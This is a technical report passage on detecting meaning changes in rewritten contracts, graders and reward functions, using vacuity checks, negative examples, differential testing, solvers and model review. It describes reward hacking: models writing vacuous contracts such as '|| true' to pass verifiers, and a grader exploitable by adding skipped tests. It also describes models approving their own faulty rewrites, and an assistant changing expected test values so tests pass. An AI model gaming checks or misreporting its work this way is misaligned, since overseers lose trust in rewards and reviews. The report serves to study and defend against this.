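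Rewarding the smallest model for passing nearly tripled its pass rate but barely raised the share of strong contracts. As with the faulty graders discussed earlier, the reward improved much faster than the quality of the work.

Some of the resulting clauses were empty. One contract contained `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. Another contract, for a method that converts an arithmetic expression into a list of numbers and operators, required every item in the list to be a number `|| true`, where `||` means "or". Without `|| true`, the clause would be false for any list containing an operator, and the verifier would reject it. Adding `|| true` makes the clause pass because it is then true for every list, whatever the items are.

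Other contracts were weak without being empty. In one task, a method finds the square marked `p` in an n × n grid. The reference contract required the method to return the position of a square containing `p`. The model trained only to pass the verifier wrote a contract that required each coordinate to be between −1 and n − 1, so returning the position of any square in the grid would satisfy it.

The reward for strength largely removed the empty contracts. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a three-billion-parameter model trained with it, and classified 60 as weak, 51 as unprovable and 4 as trivial. Because the training discouraged trivial contracts, these counts don't show how rare trivial contracts are in general. The "weak" group also included some cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons, such as a parsing error.

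### Vacuity checks

A verifier can also accept a contract because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a contract for a discount calculator originally requires the discount to be between 0 and 1. A rewrite adds a minimum discount of 5%, but writes it as a percentage:

`requires 0 <= discount && discount <= 1;`

`requires discount >= 5;`

No number meets both conditions, so there are no permitted discounts and any postcondition is vacuously true. The verifier would even accept the claim that the final price is negative.

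The same thing can happen to a mathematical theorem. In October 2026, a formalisation of formula 7.13.5 from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard online reference work, was found to have contradictory hypotheses. A proof from contradictory hypotheses can be valid and still establish nothing about the formula.

Vacuity checks look for proofs that succeed for the wrong reason. Three simple ones are:

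1. Look for a single input that satisfies all the assumptions together. For the discount contract, a solver would report that none exists.
2. See whether a trivial proof closes the goal. If the verifier can prove the postcondition without looking at the program, the postcondition places no limit on the result. This exposes `ensures true` and `-1.111 == -1.111`.
3. Replace the conclusion with an arbitrary one, such as `false`, and run the proof again. If it still succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

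The first and third checks both test whether the assumptions contradict each other. The first looks for an example that satisfies them, and the third tries to prove `false` from them. Running both is worthwhile because a solver may run out of time on either one. Only the first can show that the assumptions are consistent, since a verifier may fail to prove `false` even when they are contradictory. The second check needs some judgement when applied to theorems, because a useful theorem can have a very short proof.

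Misu and colleagues use a similar safeguard in their tests. For each example, they ask the verifier to prove that the contract accepts it and, separately, that the contract rejects it. If the contract relies on helper methods with contracts of their own, a contradiction among those contracts could make both proofs succeed, so they count such a test only when exactly one proof succeeds. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, they leave the test out instead of treating it as a rejection.

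The idea comes from model checking, a technique that examines every possible behaviour of a system such as a computer chip. A typical requirement is that every request eventually receives a grant. A chip that never sends a request meets this requirement even if it never issues a grant. In the 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed an automatic way to detect such cases. In their experience, about 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these formulas always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the chip's surroundings.

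Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to a much broader class of formulas. To test whether each part of a formula affects the result, they replace that part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and run the check again. If the formula still holds, the part was irrelevant. In the request example, replacing "eventually receives a grant" with "false" produces a formula that requires that no request ever occur. If the chip still passes, the chip never sends a request.

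The same replacement exposes the problem in the clause ending in `|| true`. Changing "the item is a number" to "false" leaves "false or true", which still holds, so the part about numbers had no effect.

A contract can pass the three simple checks and still be far too weak. In the `changeCase` contract, the letter `a` satisfies the precondition, and the postcondition excludes some results. Replacing parts one at a time would show that the precondition is unnecessary, because the method passes the verifier without it, but would not show that the postcondition is too weak. Verification fails if we replace the requirement of a capital letter with "false", so that requirement has an effect, yet a method that always returns `Q` still satisfies the contract.

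### Comparing a rewrite with its original

A rewritten contract has an original, which allows a stricter test than a vacuity check. To decide whether a new contract deserves the reward for strength, Yan and colleagues have the Dafny verifier check two implications:

old precondition ⇒ new precondition

old precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition)

Two checks together detect weakening. The first requires the new contract to cover every input the old one covered. The second requires that, on those inputs, the new contract accept only results the old one accepted. A rewrite meant to preserve the contract's meaning must also pass both checks with the contracts swapped, which detects strengthening.

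These checks catch contradictory assumptions and `ensures true`, unless the original had the same fault. They would also catch an unnecessary requirement that looks like extra care. For a program that divides 100 by x and discards the remainder, one of the models in the study required both that x not be 0 and that 100 be divisible by x. Only the first condition is necessary, since dividing 100 by 3 gives 33 without any error, but Yan and colleagues present the model's answer as making a hidden assumption explicit. If the original contract had required only that x not be 0, the first implication would fail at x = 3.

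Such comparisons are easy to misjudge by eye. For the grid task, the paper describes a printed contract from the model trained with the reward for strength as strictly stronger than the reference, but this contract accepts the position (−1, 3), which the reference rejects. The contract requires the grid to contain no `p` if both coordinates are −1, and requires the coordinates to give the position of a `p` if neither is −1. It has no rule for cases where exactly one coordinate is −1.

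The checks measure agreement with the original, not quality. One of the 60 contracts classified as weak, for a program that reads weather data, required humidity and pressure to be at least 0. The reference, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, required every value to be at least −273.15, absolute zero in degrees Celsius. That limit is sensible for a temperature, but it also permits a humidity of −100. The new contract excludes such values, so it fails the first implication even though it looks more sensible. It should still fail if the rewrite has to preserve the original.

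### Why "P if and only if Q" can be too lenient

Asking a prover for "P if and only if Q" is an unreliable way to test whether a rewritten theorem Q is equivalent in meaning to the original P. If both statements are provable, the prover can prove each one separately and combine the results, whatever they mean. For example, "There are infinitely many primes if and only if 2 + 2 = 4" is a valid theorem.

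This also matters when the rewrite stays on the same subject. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a rewrite changes "greater than 2" to "greater than 3", it no longer covers n = 3, but both statements are true, so "P if and only if Q" is also true.

The same mistake is possible with contracts. Suppose a sorting contract requires the output to contain the same items as the input in increasing order, and a rewrite drops the requirement that the items be the same. A correct sorting program meets both contracts, so the statement "the program meets the old contract if and only if it meets the new one" is true of that program. However, the new contract also accepts a program that returns an empty list. Behavioural equivalence requires the contracts to agree on every possible output, not just the outputs of one program.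 These two are not equivalent because, for the input 2, 1 and an empty output, the old contract gives "reject" and the new one gives "accept".

A theorem has no output to vary in this way, but a checker can compare its parts with those of the rewritten version. In the Fermat example, n = 3 satisfies the original condition but not the new one, which reveals the change without proving the theorem. However, a strict comparison could reject a harmless rewording that moves a condition from one part to another. For example, "if A, then B implies C" means the same as "if A and B, then C", but their parts don't match one to one.

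Two methods from October 2026, SemantEq and structure-aware equivalence, require more than a proof that one statement holds if and only if the other does. Their reported results include no false acceptances among 104 non-equivalent pairs, and a rise in recall, the share of equivalent pairs recognised, from 65.4% to 81.1%. With zero errors in 104 cases, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. At 81.1% recall, almost one in five harmless rewordings would need another check. The extra checking seems reasonable for a grader or a safety rule, where accepting a changed meaning is worse than spending a few minutes on review.

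### Examples that a contract must reject

When there is no formal original to compare against, a contract can be checked against examples. People usually test that a contract accepts correct results, but `ensures true` passes every such test. Only negative examples, which pair an input with a wrong output, can show that a contract is too weak.

Agarwal and colleagues found that models scored lower when their contracts were also tested on cases they should reject. With only the tests that a contract should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs reduced its score to 57.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less, from 82.4% to 77.8%. While working, the models could run their contracts on three sample tests per problem, but all three were cases to accept, so a contract that accepted everything would pass them.

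Good negative examples are harder to find than positive ones. The simplest method is to alter a correct output slightly. For whole numbers, Misu and colleagues, for example, add or subtract 1 or 2, or substitute 0. These changes would detect a contract that allows too wide a range of numbers, but they can miss a rule about how numbers relate to one another.

The pairing problem shows why. For the numbers 3 to 6, there are three ways to form two pairs:

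| Pairs | Correct? | Verdict of the weak contract |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (5, 6) | Yes | Accept |
| (3, 5) and (4, 6) | No, 4 and 6 share the divisor 2 | Reject |
| (3, 6) and (4, 5) | No, 3 and 6 share the divisor 3 | Accept |

Changing one number at a time in the first row's correct answer, in the five ways above, gives 20 wrong outputs. The weak contract rejects all 20 because each uses a number twice or contains a number outside the range. It would therefore get a perfect score on these negative examples without being tested on the pair (3, 6).

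That pair came from a person's mistake. On Codeforces, competitors can try to break each other's programs by submitting difficult inputs, which the site calls hacking. If the program gives a wrong answer, the input and that answer make a realistic negative example. The benchmark averages 55 wrong outputs per problem, mostly from hacks, and 21 invalid inputs.

These examples also caught errors that a model reviewer missed. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test.

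Few projects have thousands of competitors attacking their programs, but a team that rewrites a contract often has old bug reports, which contain wrong outputs from real programs. Any result that the original contract rejected can become a test for the new one. A modest number of tests may expose most faults. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what the models' scores would be with fewer tests, and found that most of the drop from adding tests came within the first 25 to 50 of each kind. This estimate covers only faults that their full set of tests can reveal.

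Negative examples are also useful while a model is still writing. Misu and colleagues gave their four scores as feedback to Codex, Claude Code and an agent of their own. All three then wrote adequate contracts for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen. Using unseen tests matters because an agent that knows the negative examples could write a contract that excludes only those examples.

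## Detecting changes by running both versions or using a solver

Graders and reward functions are programs, so anyone who still has the original can run it and the rewrite on the same inputs and compare the results. The hard part is choosing inputs that would reveal a difference. The pass-rate formulas f and g differ only when some tests are skipped or there are no tests, and most people would first try examples where tests exist and none are skipped.

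### Recording what the original does

The first step is to keep a copy of the original that still runs, along with the exact versions of the libraries it uses, since they may implement part of the rule. A script then runs this copy on a set of inputs and saves everything it produces, including error messages, the types of returned values and any changes to files. These saved outputs become tests for the rewrite. Hong and colleagues built the fixed checks for their migration tasks this way.

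The original's outputs serve as the right answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand. Liang and colleagues advise asking who proposed each test's input, who determined its expected output, and what confirmed that output. In a test of a rewrite, a model can safely propose the inputs as long as the expected outputs come from the original. If the model also writes the expected outputs, a misunderstanding of the code can end up in the tests as well.

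Answers from earlier training runs are convenient inputs for a grader, but those from training on f will contain few empty results, because f never rewarded them. Someone therefore has to add unusual inputs.

### Trying every small input

An input to the pass-rate pair is just three counts. With at most two tests, there are ten possibilities:

| Passed | Failed | Skipped | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
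| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The formulas disagree in five rows, each with either a skipped test or no tests. Ten runs have found both differences.

A computer can check many more combinations. There are 286 with up to 10 tests and 176,851 with up to 100, and checking the larger set takes about a second. The numbers grow faster if the order of the results matters. There are 88,573 ordered lists of up to 10 results, but more than five billion of up to 20.

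This method depends on knowing what an input can contain. Someone who thinks tests only pass or fail would enumerate those two outcomes and find the empty case but miss the skipped tests. The common Python framework pytest has other outcomes too, such as errors and expected failures, so it is safer to take the list from its documentation than from memory.

### Random inputs and how often they miss

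When the inputs are too varied to list, a program can generate them at random, as Dristi and Dwyer did in their differential testing of AI rewrites. For example, the program might generate a test suite with five passed, two failed and two skipped tests, for which f returns 0.56 and g returns 0.78.

The result shows that the formulas differ but not why. Testing tools therefore shrink the input by removing one item at a time while the two versions still disagree. Here, the tool can remove everything except one skipped test, and then that test too, because f and g also disagree on an empty suite. So the tool reports only the empty suite, and an engineer who repairs only that case still has a faulty grader. Running the comparison again after the repair would reveal the disagreement on a skipped test.

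Rare cases are the main weakness of random testing. If two versions differ on a share δ of the generated inputs, the chance that m independent inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)ᵐ.

Suppose the generator picks the number of tests uniformly from 0 to 999, so that one suite in 1,000 is empty. These are the chances of never trying an empty suite:

| Random inputs | Chance of missing the empty suite |
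|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

One run of a deliberate test with an empty suite always reveals the difference. Random inputs will never reveal it if the generator's suite sizes start at 1 instead of 0.

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) gives the same formula but argues, more optimistically, that hundreds of random tests are enough in practice because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs. That may well be true of coding mistakes in general, but it is less reassuring for a reward function, since training can make an outcome that starts at one in 1,000 the most common.

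Small inputs and random inputs also tend to find different things. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, compared security patches with the code they replaced. The patches changed behaviour on purpose, but they show how unevenly a change can be spread over the inputs. In three of them, the difference depends on a single 32-bit number:

| Patched program | Values on which the versions differ | Do 0, 1 and 2 reveal it? | Chance that 1,000 random values reveal it |
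|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 0 | Yes | 0.00002% |
| Linux graphics driver | Above 536,870,911 | No | Nearly 100% |
| Linux networking code | 8 to 63 | No | 0.001% |

Neither method detects the last change. An engineer could still find it by testing values around every limit in either version of the code. Here those limits are presumably 8 and 64.

### Rules that every version should obey

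In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input. A library such as Hypothesis for Python then tries to find inputs that break the rule, and simplifies any it finds. One such rule is that f and g give the same result. Other rules can be checked without the original. For example, a suite with no passed tests should never earn full marks, and g breaks this rule on the empty suite.

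A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the result should change when the input changes. It is useful when nobody knows the right result for any particular input. A natural one for a reward is that adding a failed test must never raise it. But both formulas satisfy that relation, so it can't separate them. Others can:

| Relation | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a failed test never raises the reward | Holds | Holds |
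| Adding a passed test never lowers the reward | Holds | Holds |
| Adding a skipped test never raises the reward | Holds | Fails |
| Deleting every test never raises the reward | Holds | Fails |

Under g, a program whose only test fails earns 0. A model that can add 99 skipped tests to the suite can raise the reward to 0.99.

A rewrite can satisfy all four relations without being equivalent to the original, as the square of f does. The relations are most useful when the author wants the formula to change and a comparison with the original would show differences everywhere.

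Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. Like the score that used faulty versions of `changeCase`, it plants small changes in a program, and it reports the changes that no test detects. Here are four changes to f, with the two ordinary examples from the beginning of the report (four passed tests, and three passed with one failed):

| Planted change | Do the two ordinary examples detect it? | A small input that detects it |
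|---|---|---|
| Count failed tests instead of passed ones | Yes | One passed test |
| Give 1 instead of 0 when there are no tests | No | No tests |
| Count skipped tests as passed | No | One skipped test |
| Divide by passed plus failed instead of total | No | One passed and one skipped |

Making the second and third changes together turns f into g. If a team had run this check before asking for a shorter formula, it would have known that its tests could not detect the rewrite it later received.

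As with `changeCase`, some planted changes have no effect. For example, replacing "total is above 0" with "total is not 0" changes nothing, because the total is a count and can't be negative. A person or a solver has to recognise these cases, which slows the method down.

### Tests written by a model

Writing all these tests takes time, so people often ask a model to do it. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, examined whether such tests follow the meaning of the code. Eight models wrote tests for Java and Python programs, and the researchers kept only programs for which every test passed. They then made 14 kinds of edit. Five kinds changed the meaning, for instance by ending a loop one step early. The other nine changed only the surface, for instance by adding an empty `else` or a misleading comment. In a new session, the model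 saw only the edited program and wrote tests for it:

| | After a change in meaning | After a surface edit |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines edited | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| New tests that passed | 66.5% | 78.9% |
| Branches of the program that the tests covered (76.1% before the edit) | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| Match rate between old and new tests | 29.3% | 18.1% |

The models replaced more of their tests after surface edits than after changes in meaning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the surface edits were larger. The study also matched tests by the lines of code they execute, so adding lines could lower the match rate by itself.

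The pass rates also need caution because the researchers selected programs on which a model's first attempt was perfect. A second attempt on the same unchanged program would probably have been worse on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to try 2,155 Python programs to reach its quota of 100 perfect first attempts.

The failed tests are more informative. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on programs whose meaning had changed, 99% passed on the original program and also executed the edited part. One program counts distinct strings, and the edit makes it ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings that expected 10, but the edited program prints 9. Haroon and colleagues think the models were recalling similar programs from their training data. A model could also have worked out the program's purpose from the rest of the code and treated the edit as a mistake, as a human reader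 might.

A failure like this is useful to anyone checking a rewrite, because a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version has detected a change. But an assistant told to make all the tests pass may wrongly change the expected 10 to 9. Running the test on both versions before anyone edits it avoids this.

*SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares two versions of a program by running the same tests on both. A test for the old code often won't compile against the new code after a change as simple as a renamed method, so the tool has a model write a small extra class that reaches the changed code only through methods available in both versions. The model then writes tests for that class, and the tool counts any difference in their results as a change in behaviour.

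One motivating example is a real edit to an Apache project. A method copied an array into a new list and returned it, and a developer shortened this to a single call, `Arrays.asList(tokens)`. The list from this call has the same contents, so a test that compares only the contents would pass. But the program now stops with an error if a caller adds an item, and replacing an item in the list also changes the original array.

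The tool correctly classified 76% of 183 edits from seven Java projects. It raised no false alarms, but it found only 53 of the 95 edits that changed behaviour. Some of the misses may be due to the researchers counting any added functionality as a change, even making a private method public. A test that has to compile against both versions can't call a method that was private in one of them.

Nearly all the detections (98%) came from tests of the extra class, whereas tests of the project's own calling code could find only about 15%. In half the cases, nothing in the project called the changed code. When Randoop, a conventional test generator, replaced the model, it did much worse and produced no result for 45% of the edits. ChatGPT reached 86% accuracy just by reading each edit, but about one in six of its alarms was false, and it provided no failing test to show what had changed.

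### Asking a solver for a difference

Every method so far tries particular inputs. A solver can search all of them at once by reasoning about the formulas. Write p, q and s for the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests. The question for the solver is whether

f(p, q, s) ≠ g(p, q, s) for some whole numbers p, q, s ≥ 0.

If such numbers exist, the solver returns an example. Otherwise it reports that the condition is unsatisfiable, which proves that the formulas agree everywhere. The person using it can exclude each difference in turn and ask again:

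| Assumption | A possible result |
|---|---|
| None | They differ at p = 0, q = 0, s = 0 |
| At least one test | They differ at p = 0, q = 0, s = 1 |
| At least one test, none skipped | No difference exists |

The last result agrees with the earlier formula for the gap between f and g, skipped / total, which is 0 when no test is skipped. The proof covers suites of any size, but it assumes that no test is skipped. If the engineer's test framework allows skipped tests, f and g can still differ.

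Sarker and colleagues automate the search for such assumptions. Their tool splits the range of an input in half and uses the solver to check whether the two versions agree on all, none or only some of the inputs in each half. Where they agree on only some, it splits the range again. The tool produced a condition for 81.4% of 118 pairs of short C programs. It also found five pairs in a standard benchmark that were labeled "equivalent" but gave different results when an integer overflowed.

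For ordinary code, a tool first has to turn the program into formulas. Symbolic execution does this by running the program on symbols instead of values and collecting the conditions that lead to each path. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) used it to check source code reconstructed from compiled software. Symbolic execution covered more of the code on average than random testing, and it found differences in reconstructions that had passed all the supplied tests. Functions that depend on files or other programs, which would include many graders, need extra modelling.

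CrossHair is a current tool of this kind for Python, the language of most graders. It searches for an input on which two functions return different values, raise different errors or change their arguments differently. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* to compare programs that models had written for the same task. One task was to find the largest product of any non-empty group of numbers in a list. Ten candidate programs passed all the public examples, but CrossHair found that for the list [0, 0, −1], one returned 0 and another returned 1. The right answer is 0, and the 1 probably comes from taking the product of an empty list.

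With a limit of 15 seconds per condition, CrossHair's verdicts agreed with the reference labels 88% of the time on average. The labels came from the benchmarks' own tests, so some disagreements may be errors in the labels. On the harder of the two benchmarks, telling the tool which inputs the task allows raised agreement from 72% to 87%, partly because it no longer reported differences on invalid inputs. Cho and colleagues treated two programs as equivalent whenever the tool found no difference within the time limit. This is reasonable for choosing the most promising of ten candidates, but too lenient for approving a grader, where failing to find a difference should be recorded separately from establishing that none exists.

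### Checking each translation, and why every tool has limits

Nobody can prove in advance that a language model will always preserve the meaning of what it rewrites. Compiler researchers faced a similar problem with programs too complicated to verify. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each translation afterward instead of proving the translator correct. This works equally well when the translator is an AI system, because the check needs only the two texts and a common way to describe what they mean.

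No tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For any program P, we can write two small functions, A and B, that each take a number n. A always returns 0. B runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has finished by then, and 0 otherwise. A and B are equivalent exactly when P never finishes. So a tool that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

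The usual workaround is bounded checking, which covers every input up to some limit. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of Alive2, a tool that LLVM compiler developers use widely. Alive2 checks numbers of a fixed size, follows loops for a fixed number of rounds, and can run out of time on complicated arithmetic. If a rewritten grader reads only the first ten test results, a check that follows its loop for ten rounds would find nothing wrong.

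Liao and colleagues combine a language model with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For each compiler transformation, the model tries to prove that the new code is faithful, and separately proposes inputs on which the new code might fail. Lean accepts only a complete proof or a valid counterexample, so the model's mistakes can waste time but can't produce a false verdict. The system settled 147 of 148 cases, including 10 on which Alive2 had timed out. The cases were short pieces of compiler code, and those with loops all came from a restricted class.

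### When the proof and the running program disagree

A solver checks a mathematical model of the program, and the model can omit details of how the program runs. With three passed tests and seven failed, f and g both equal exactly 3/10, so a solver that works with exact fractions finds no difference. In Python, f returns 0.3 and g returns 0.30000000000000004, because computers round fractions such as 7/10. The difference is usually harmless, but it matters if a later line rejects every score above 0.3.

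*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes Ironproof, a commercial tool that translates programs from COBOL, an old language still common in banking, into Python and uses a solver to compare the two versions. In its example, a hand-written translation of a tax calculation has `<` where the original has `<=`. The solver finds that the results differ at an income of exactly 191,950, where the original calculates a tax of 46,068 and the translation calculates 61,424. Tests with typical incomes such as 30,000 or 75,000 would not reveal the difference.

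The tool proved 606 translations equivalent. In an earlier version, Blain ran 49 of the proved programs through a real COBOL compiler, and 24 of them gave a different value from the Python model for at least one variable. This was mainly because COBOL cuts a number to fit the field that stores it, whereas the solver's model gave every number unlimited precision. In 13 of the 49 cases, the model matched the compiler but the generated Python file did not, because running the file called an empty function.

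These results are from the tool's own developer, who had little incentive to publish them, and the sample consisted of the simplest programs. A solver's verdict of "equivalent" should come with a few hundred ordinary runs of both programs. These runs take little compute, and the first one would probably have exposed the empty function.

The proofs also covered less than their number suggests. Of the 606 programs, 540 take no input, so a proof about any of these covers a single calculation. Only 14 proofs covered a result that depends on an input the solver could vary. When judging a tool's reported proof rate, it helps to know how many inputs each proof covers.

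### Deciding what a difference means

A reported difference may be an error, an intended repair, or the result of an input that can't occur. In the pass-rate pair, giving full marks to an empty test suite is an error, because nobody decided to reward having no tests.

The case of skipped tests is less clear, because an author may have good reason not to penalise them. But g counts skipped tests as passes rather than ignoring them. With one passed test, one failed and two skipped, g gives 0.75, whereas ignoring the skipped tests would give 0.5. After seeing this example, the author may find that a third formula is best.

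When a change is intended, it is useful to check that it affects only the inputs it should. Sarker and colleagues compared good security patches with bad ones that removed a fault by hard-coding a safe value or rejecting far too many inputs. On average, the good patches changed the result on 29% of inputs and the bad ones on 97%. The share alone is a poor guide to a change's importance, though. The FFmpeg patch changed the result for only one value, which was the security fault.

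A claim that an input can't occur needs evidence. If a solver treats the number of passed tests and the total as unrelated, it may report a difference for five passes out of three tests. Requiring the outcomes to sum to the total would remove this seemingly impossible case, but that rule can fail because pytest can list one test twice, as a pass and as an error, if the test succeeds and its clean-up then fails. For a grader, the input must also be impossible whatever the model submits, including a program designed to interfere with the tests.

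The person responsible for the specification should decide whether a difference is wanted, and someone who knows the training system should decide whether an input can occur. The model that wrote the rewrite is poorly suited to either decision because it may defend its own misreading. Such decisions can be hard even for experienced people. Three *SemaDiff* researchers labelling their 183 edits had to discuss 41 of them before agreeing whether the behaviour had changed.

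If nobody can say what the author wanted, keeping the original behaviour is safest. Whatever the decision, the input that revealed the difference should become a permanent test. If the decision is that an input can't occur, the program should check for it and stop with an error instead of returning a score. For example, a version of g that stops with an error on empty suites and suites with skipped tests would enforce the solver's assumption.

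## Whether a model can review a rewrite for changed meaning

Running two versions side by side works only for specifications that can be executed. A model can read both versions of any text, including a plain-language instruction, and judge whether they mean the same thing. This is also cheap. In tests by Gheyi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reviewed a pair of short Java programs in about three seconds, at a cost of about a third of a cent. Asking the model that wrote the rewrite to review it is the simplest option, but probably the least reliable.

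### When a model reviews its own rewrite

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, wrote 60 functions of at most ten lines in Python 2, an old version of the language, and asked 11 models to convert them to Python 3. Twenty of the functions were traps, for which an obvious conversion runs but gives different results. Another 20 needed an unambiguous update, such as replacing a command that no longer exists. The last 20 were controls, such as adding two numbers, which work unchanged in both versions. Each model converted each function with three differently worded prompts, for 1,980 rewrites in all, and a program compared the results with those of the originals:

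| Functions | Rewrites that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Traps | 39.7% |
| Unambiguous updates | 12.7% |
| Controls | 7.0% |

Two models made 40 of the 46 changes to controls, and six models made none.

Division was the most common problem. In Python 2, `5 / 2` gives 2 because dividing two integers discards the fraction, but in Python 3 it gives 2.5. A faithful conversion must replace `/` with `//`. Models changed the behaviour of 57% of the functions that depended on number rules like this one. More insistent instructions didn't help. Across all 60 functions, the prompt warning that other programs relied on the result led to the most changes in behaviour, 32% compared with 19% for a direct request to preserve behaviour.

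In a separate call, each model then received the old function and its own new one, and had to answer yes or no to whether behaviour was the same. The prompt didn't reveal who had written the new version. Of the 262 traps where behaviour had changed, the models approved 83, or 31.7%. The rate varied enormously between models, which the paper identifies only by number:

| Model | Traps changed | Changes it then approved |
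|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| M4 | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| M2 | 35 | 27 (77%) |
| M8 | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| M6 | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| Six others | 123 | 0 |

Reddy and colleagues write that five models approved none of their own changes, but their results list six. Three models account for 70 of the 83 wrong approvals, so few models are close to the average of 31.7%.

M1's explanations show that a review can fail even when the model states the relevant fact. In one, M1 correctly stated that Python 2 performs integer division on two integers and Python 3 performs floating-point division. It then concluded, "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same". But the difference in division is why the rewrite is wrong. A person skimming this review might trust the approval more because it comes with an accurate account of the danger.

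The six models with no wrong approvals may not be good reviewers. A model that rejected every rewrite would also have no wrong approvals, and Reddy and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected faithful rewrites. M5, one of the six, changed 65% of the traps and 38% of the controls, so it probably isn't an unusually careful reader of code.

### How strict the comparison has to be

These rates depend on what counts as the same result. Reddy and colleagues required the same value and the same type, because Python's ordinary equality test treats the integer 2 and the decimal number 2.0 as equal:

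| Expression | Python 2 | Python 3 | Ordinary equality | Type-strict comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `5 / 2` | 2 | 2.5 | Different | Different |
| `4 / 2` | 2 | 2.0 | Same | Different |

With ordinary equality, which treats 1 and 1.0 as equal, the share of traps with changed behaviour falls from 39.7% to about 26.7%. But this comparison misses a changed division whenever the test inputs divide evenly. The difference can matter even on those inputs, since Python accepts 2 as a list index but raises an error on 2.0. For a reward, 1 and 1.0 would usually have the same effect, so the 39.7% figure probably overstates the harm to a grader.

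Many of the models' replies put an explanation around the code, and a simple program for extracting the code failed on them. Counting those failures as changes would have raised the rate for controls from 7.0% to about 23%.

The experiment used very short functions with deliberate traps and covered only one change of language, so 39.7% isn't a rate for ordinary code. Most of the models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, were old by May 2026, although the experiment also included GPT-5.1. Each model gave only a plain yes-or-no review, without tools or a second model. Repeating the experiment would cost about $3.40 at the original prices, so a team could easily run it on the model it uses.

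### Detection rates and false alarms

Models do better in studies where a conventional refactoring tool made the change and the model only had to review it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira, 2025) tested several small models on 70 faulty refactorings in Java and Python. Phi-4, a Microsoft model that runs on a laptop, rejected 71.4% of them for the right reason, and OpenAI's o1-mini rejected 70%. Phi-4 rejected another 21.4% for a wrong reason, which the study counted as failures. The 84.3% reported for o3-mini-high is a combined rate, because it counts o1-mini's successes plus o3-mini-high's successes on the cases o1-mini missed. Every refactoring was faulty, so the study could not measure how often the models reject correct ones.

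The newer Java study, by Gheyi and colleagues, measured both missed changes and false alarms. Of the 41 refactorings that compiled but changed behaviour, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b each detected 38 on the first attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 40. Of 50 correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected two and gpt-oss-20b seven. The faulty examples came from public bug reports going back to 2005, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The programs were also short, at no more than 28 lines.

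The detection rate can depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. People often set it to 0 to get reproducible answers, but at 0 GPT-5.4 detected only 58.5% of the changes in behaviour, compared with 92.7% at its default temperature.

Real projects are often too long to show a model in full, so Oliveira and colleagues gave the models reviewing the code only a diff, which lists the changed lines with a little of the surrounding code. They used 217 refactorings of TextBlob, a Python library. An experienced developer judged from the same diffs that 64 of them changed behaviour. By majority vote over three runs, gpt-oss-20b had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.67, which works out to 58 of the 64 changes detected and 29 false alarms on the 153 refactorings the developer had accepted. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a stronger model that reviewed each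 diff once, flagged all 64 changes but also 133 of the 153 accepted refactorings.

False alarms matter more when most rewrites are faithful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewrites change behaviour, and the measured rates apply:

| Reviewer | Changed rewrites flagged | Faithful rewrites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole programs | 46 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 55% |
| gpt-oss-20b, diffs | 45 of 50 | 180 of 950 | 20% |
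| GPT-5.2 Thinking, diffs | 50 of 50 | 826 of 950 | 6% |

The first row combines two tests, and GPT-5.4 used more reasoning on the correct refactorings than on the faulty ones. Even so, gpt-oss-20b would be useful as a first filter, because only about 5 of the 775 rewrites it let through would be faulty. GPT-5.2 would hardly reduce the work.

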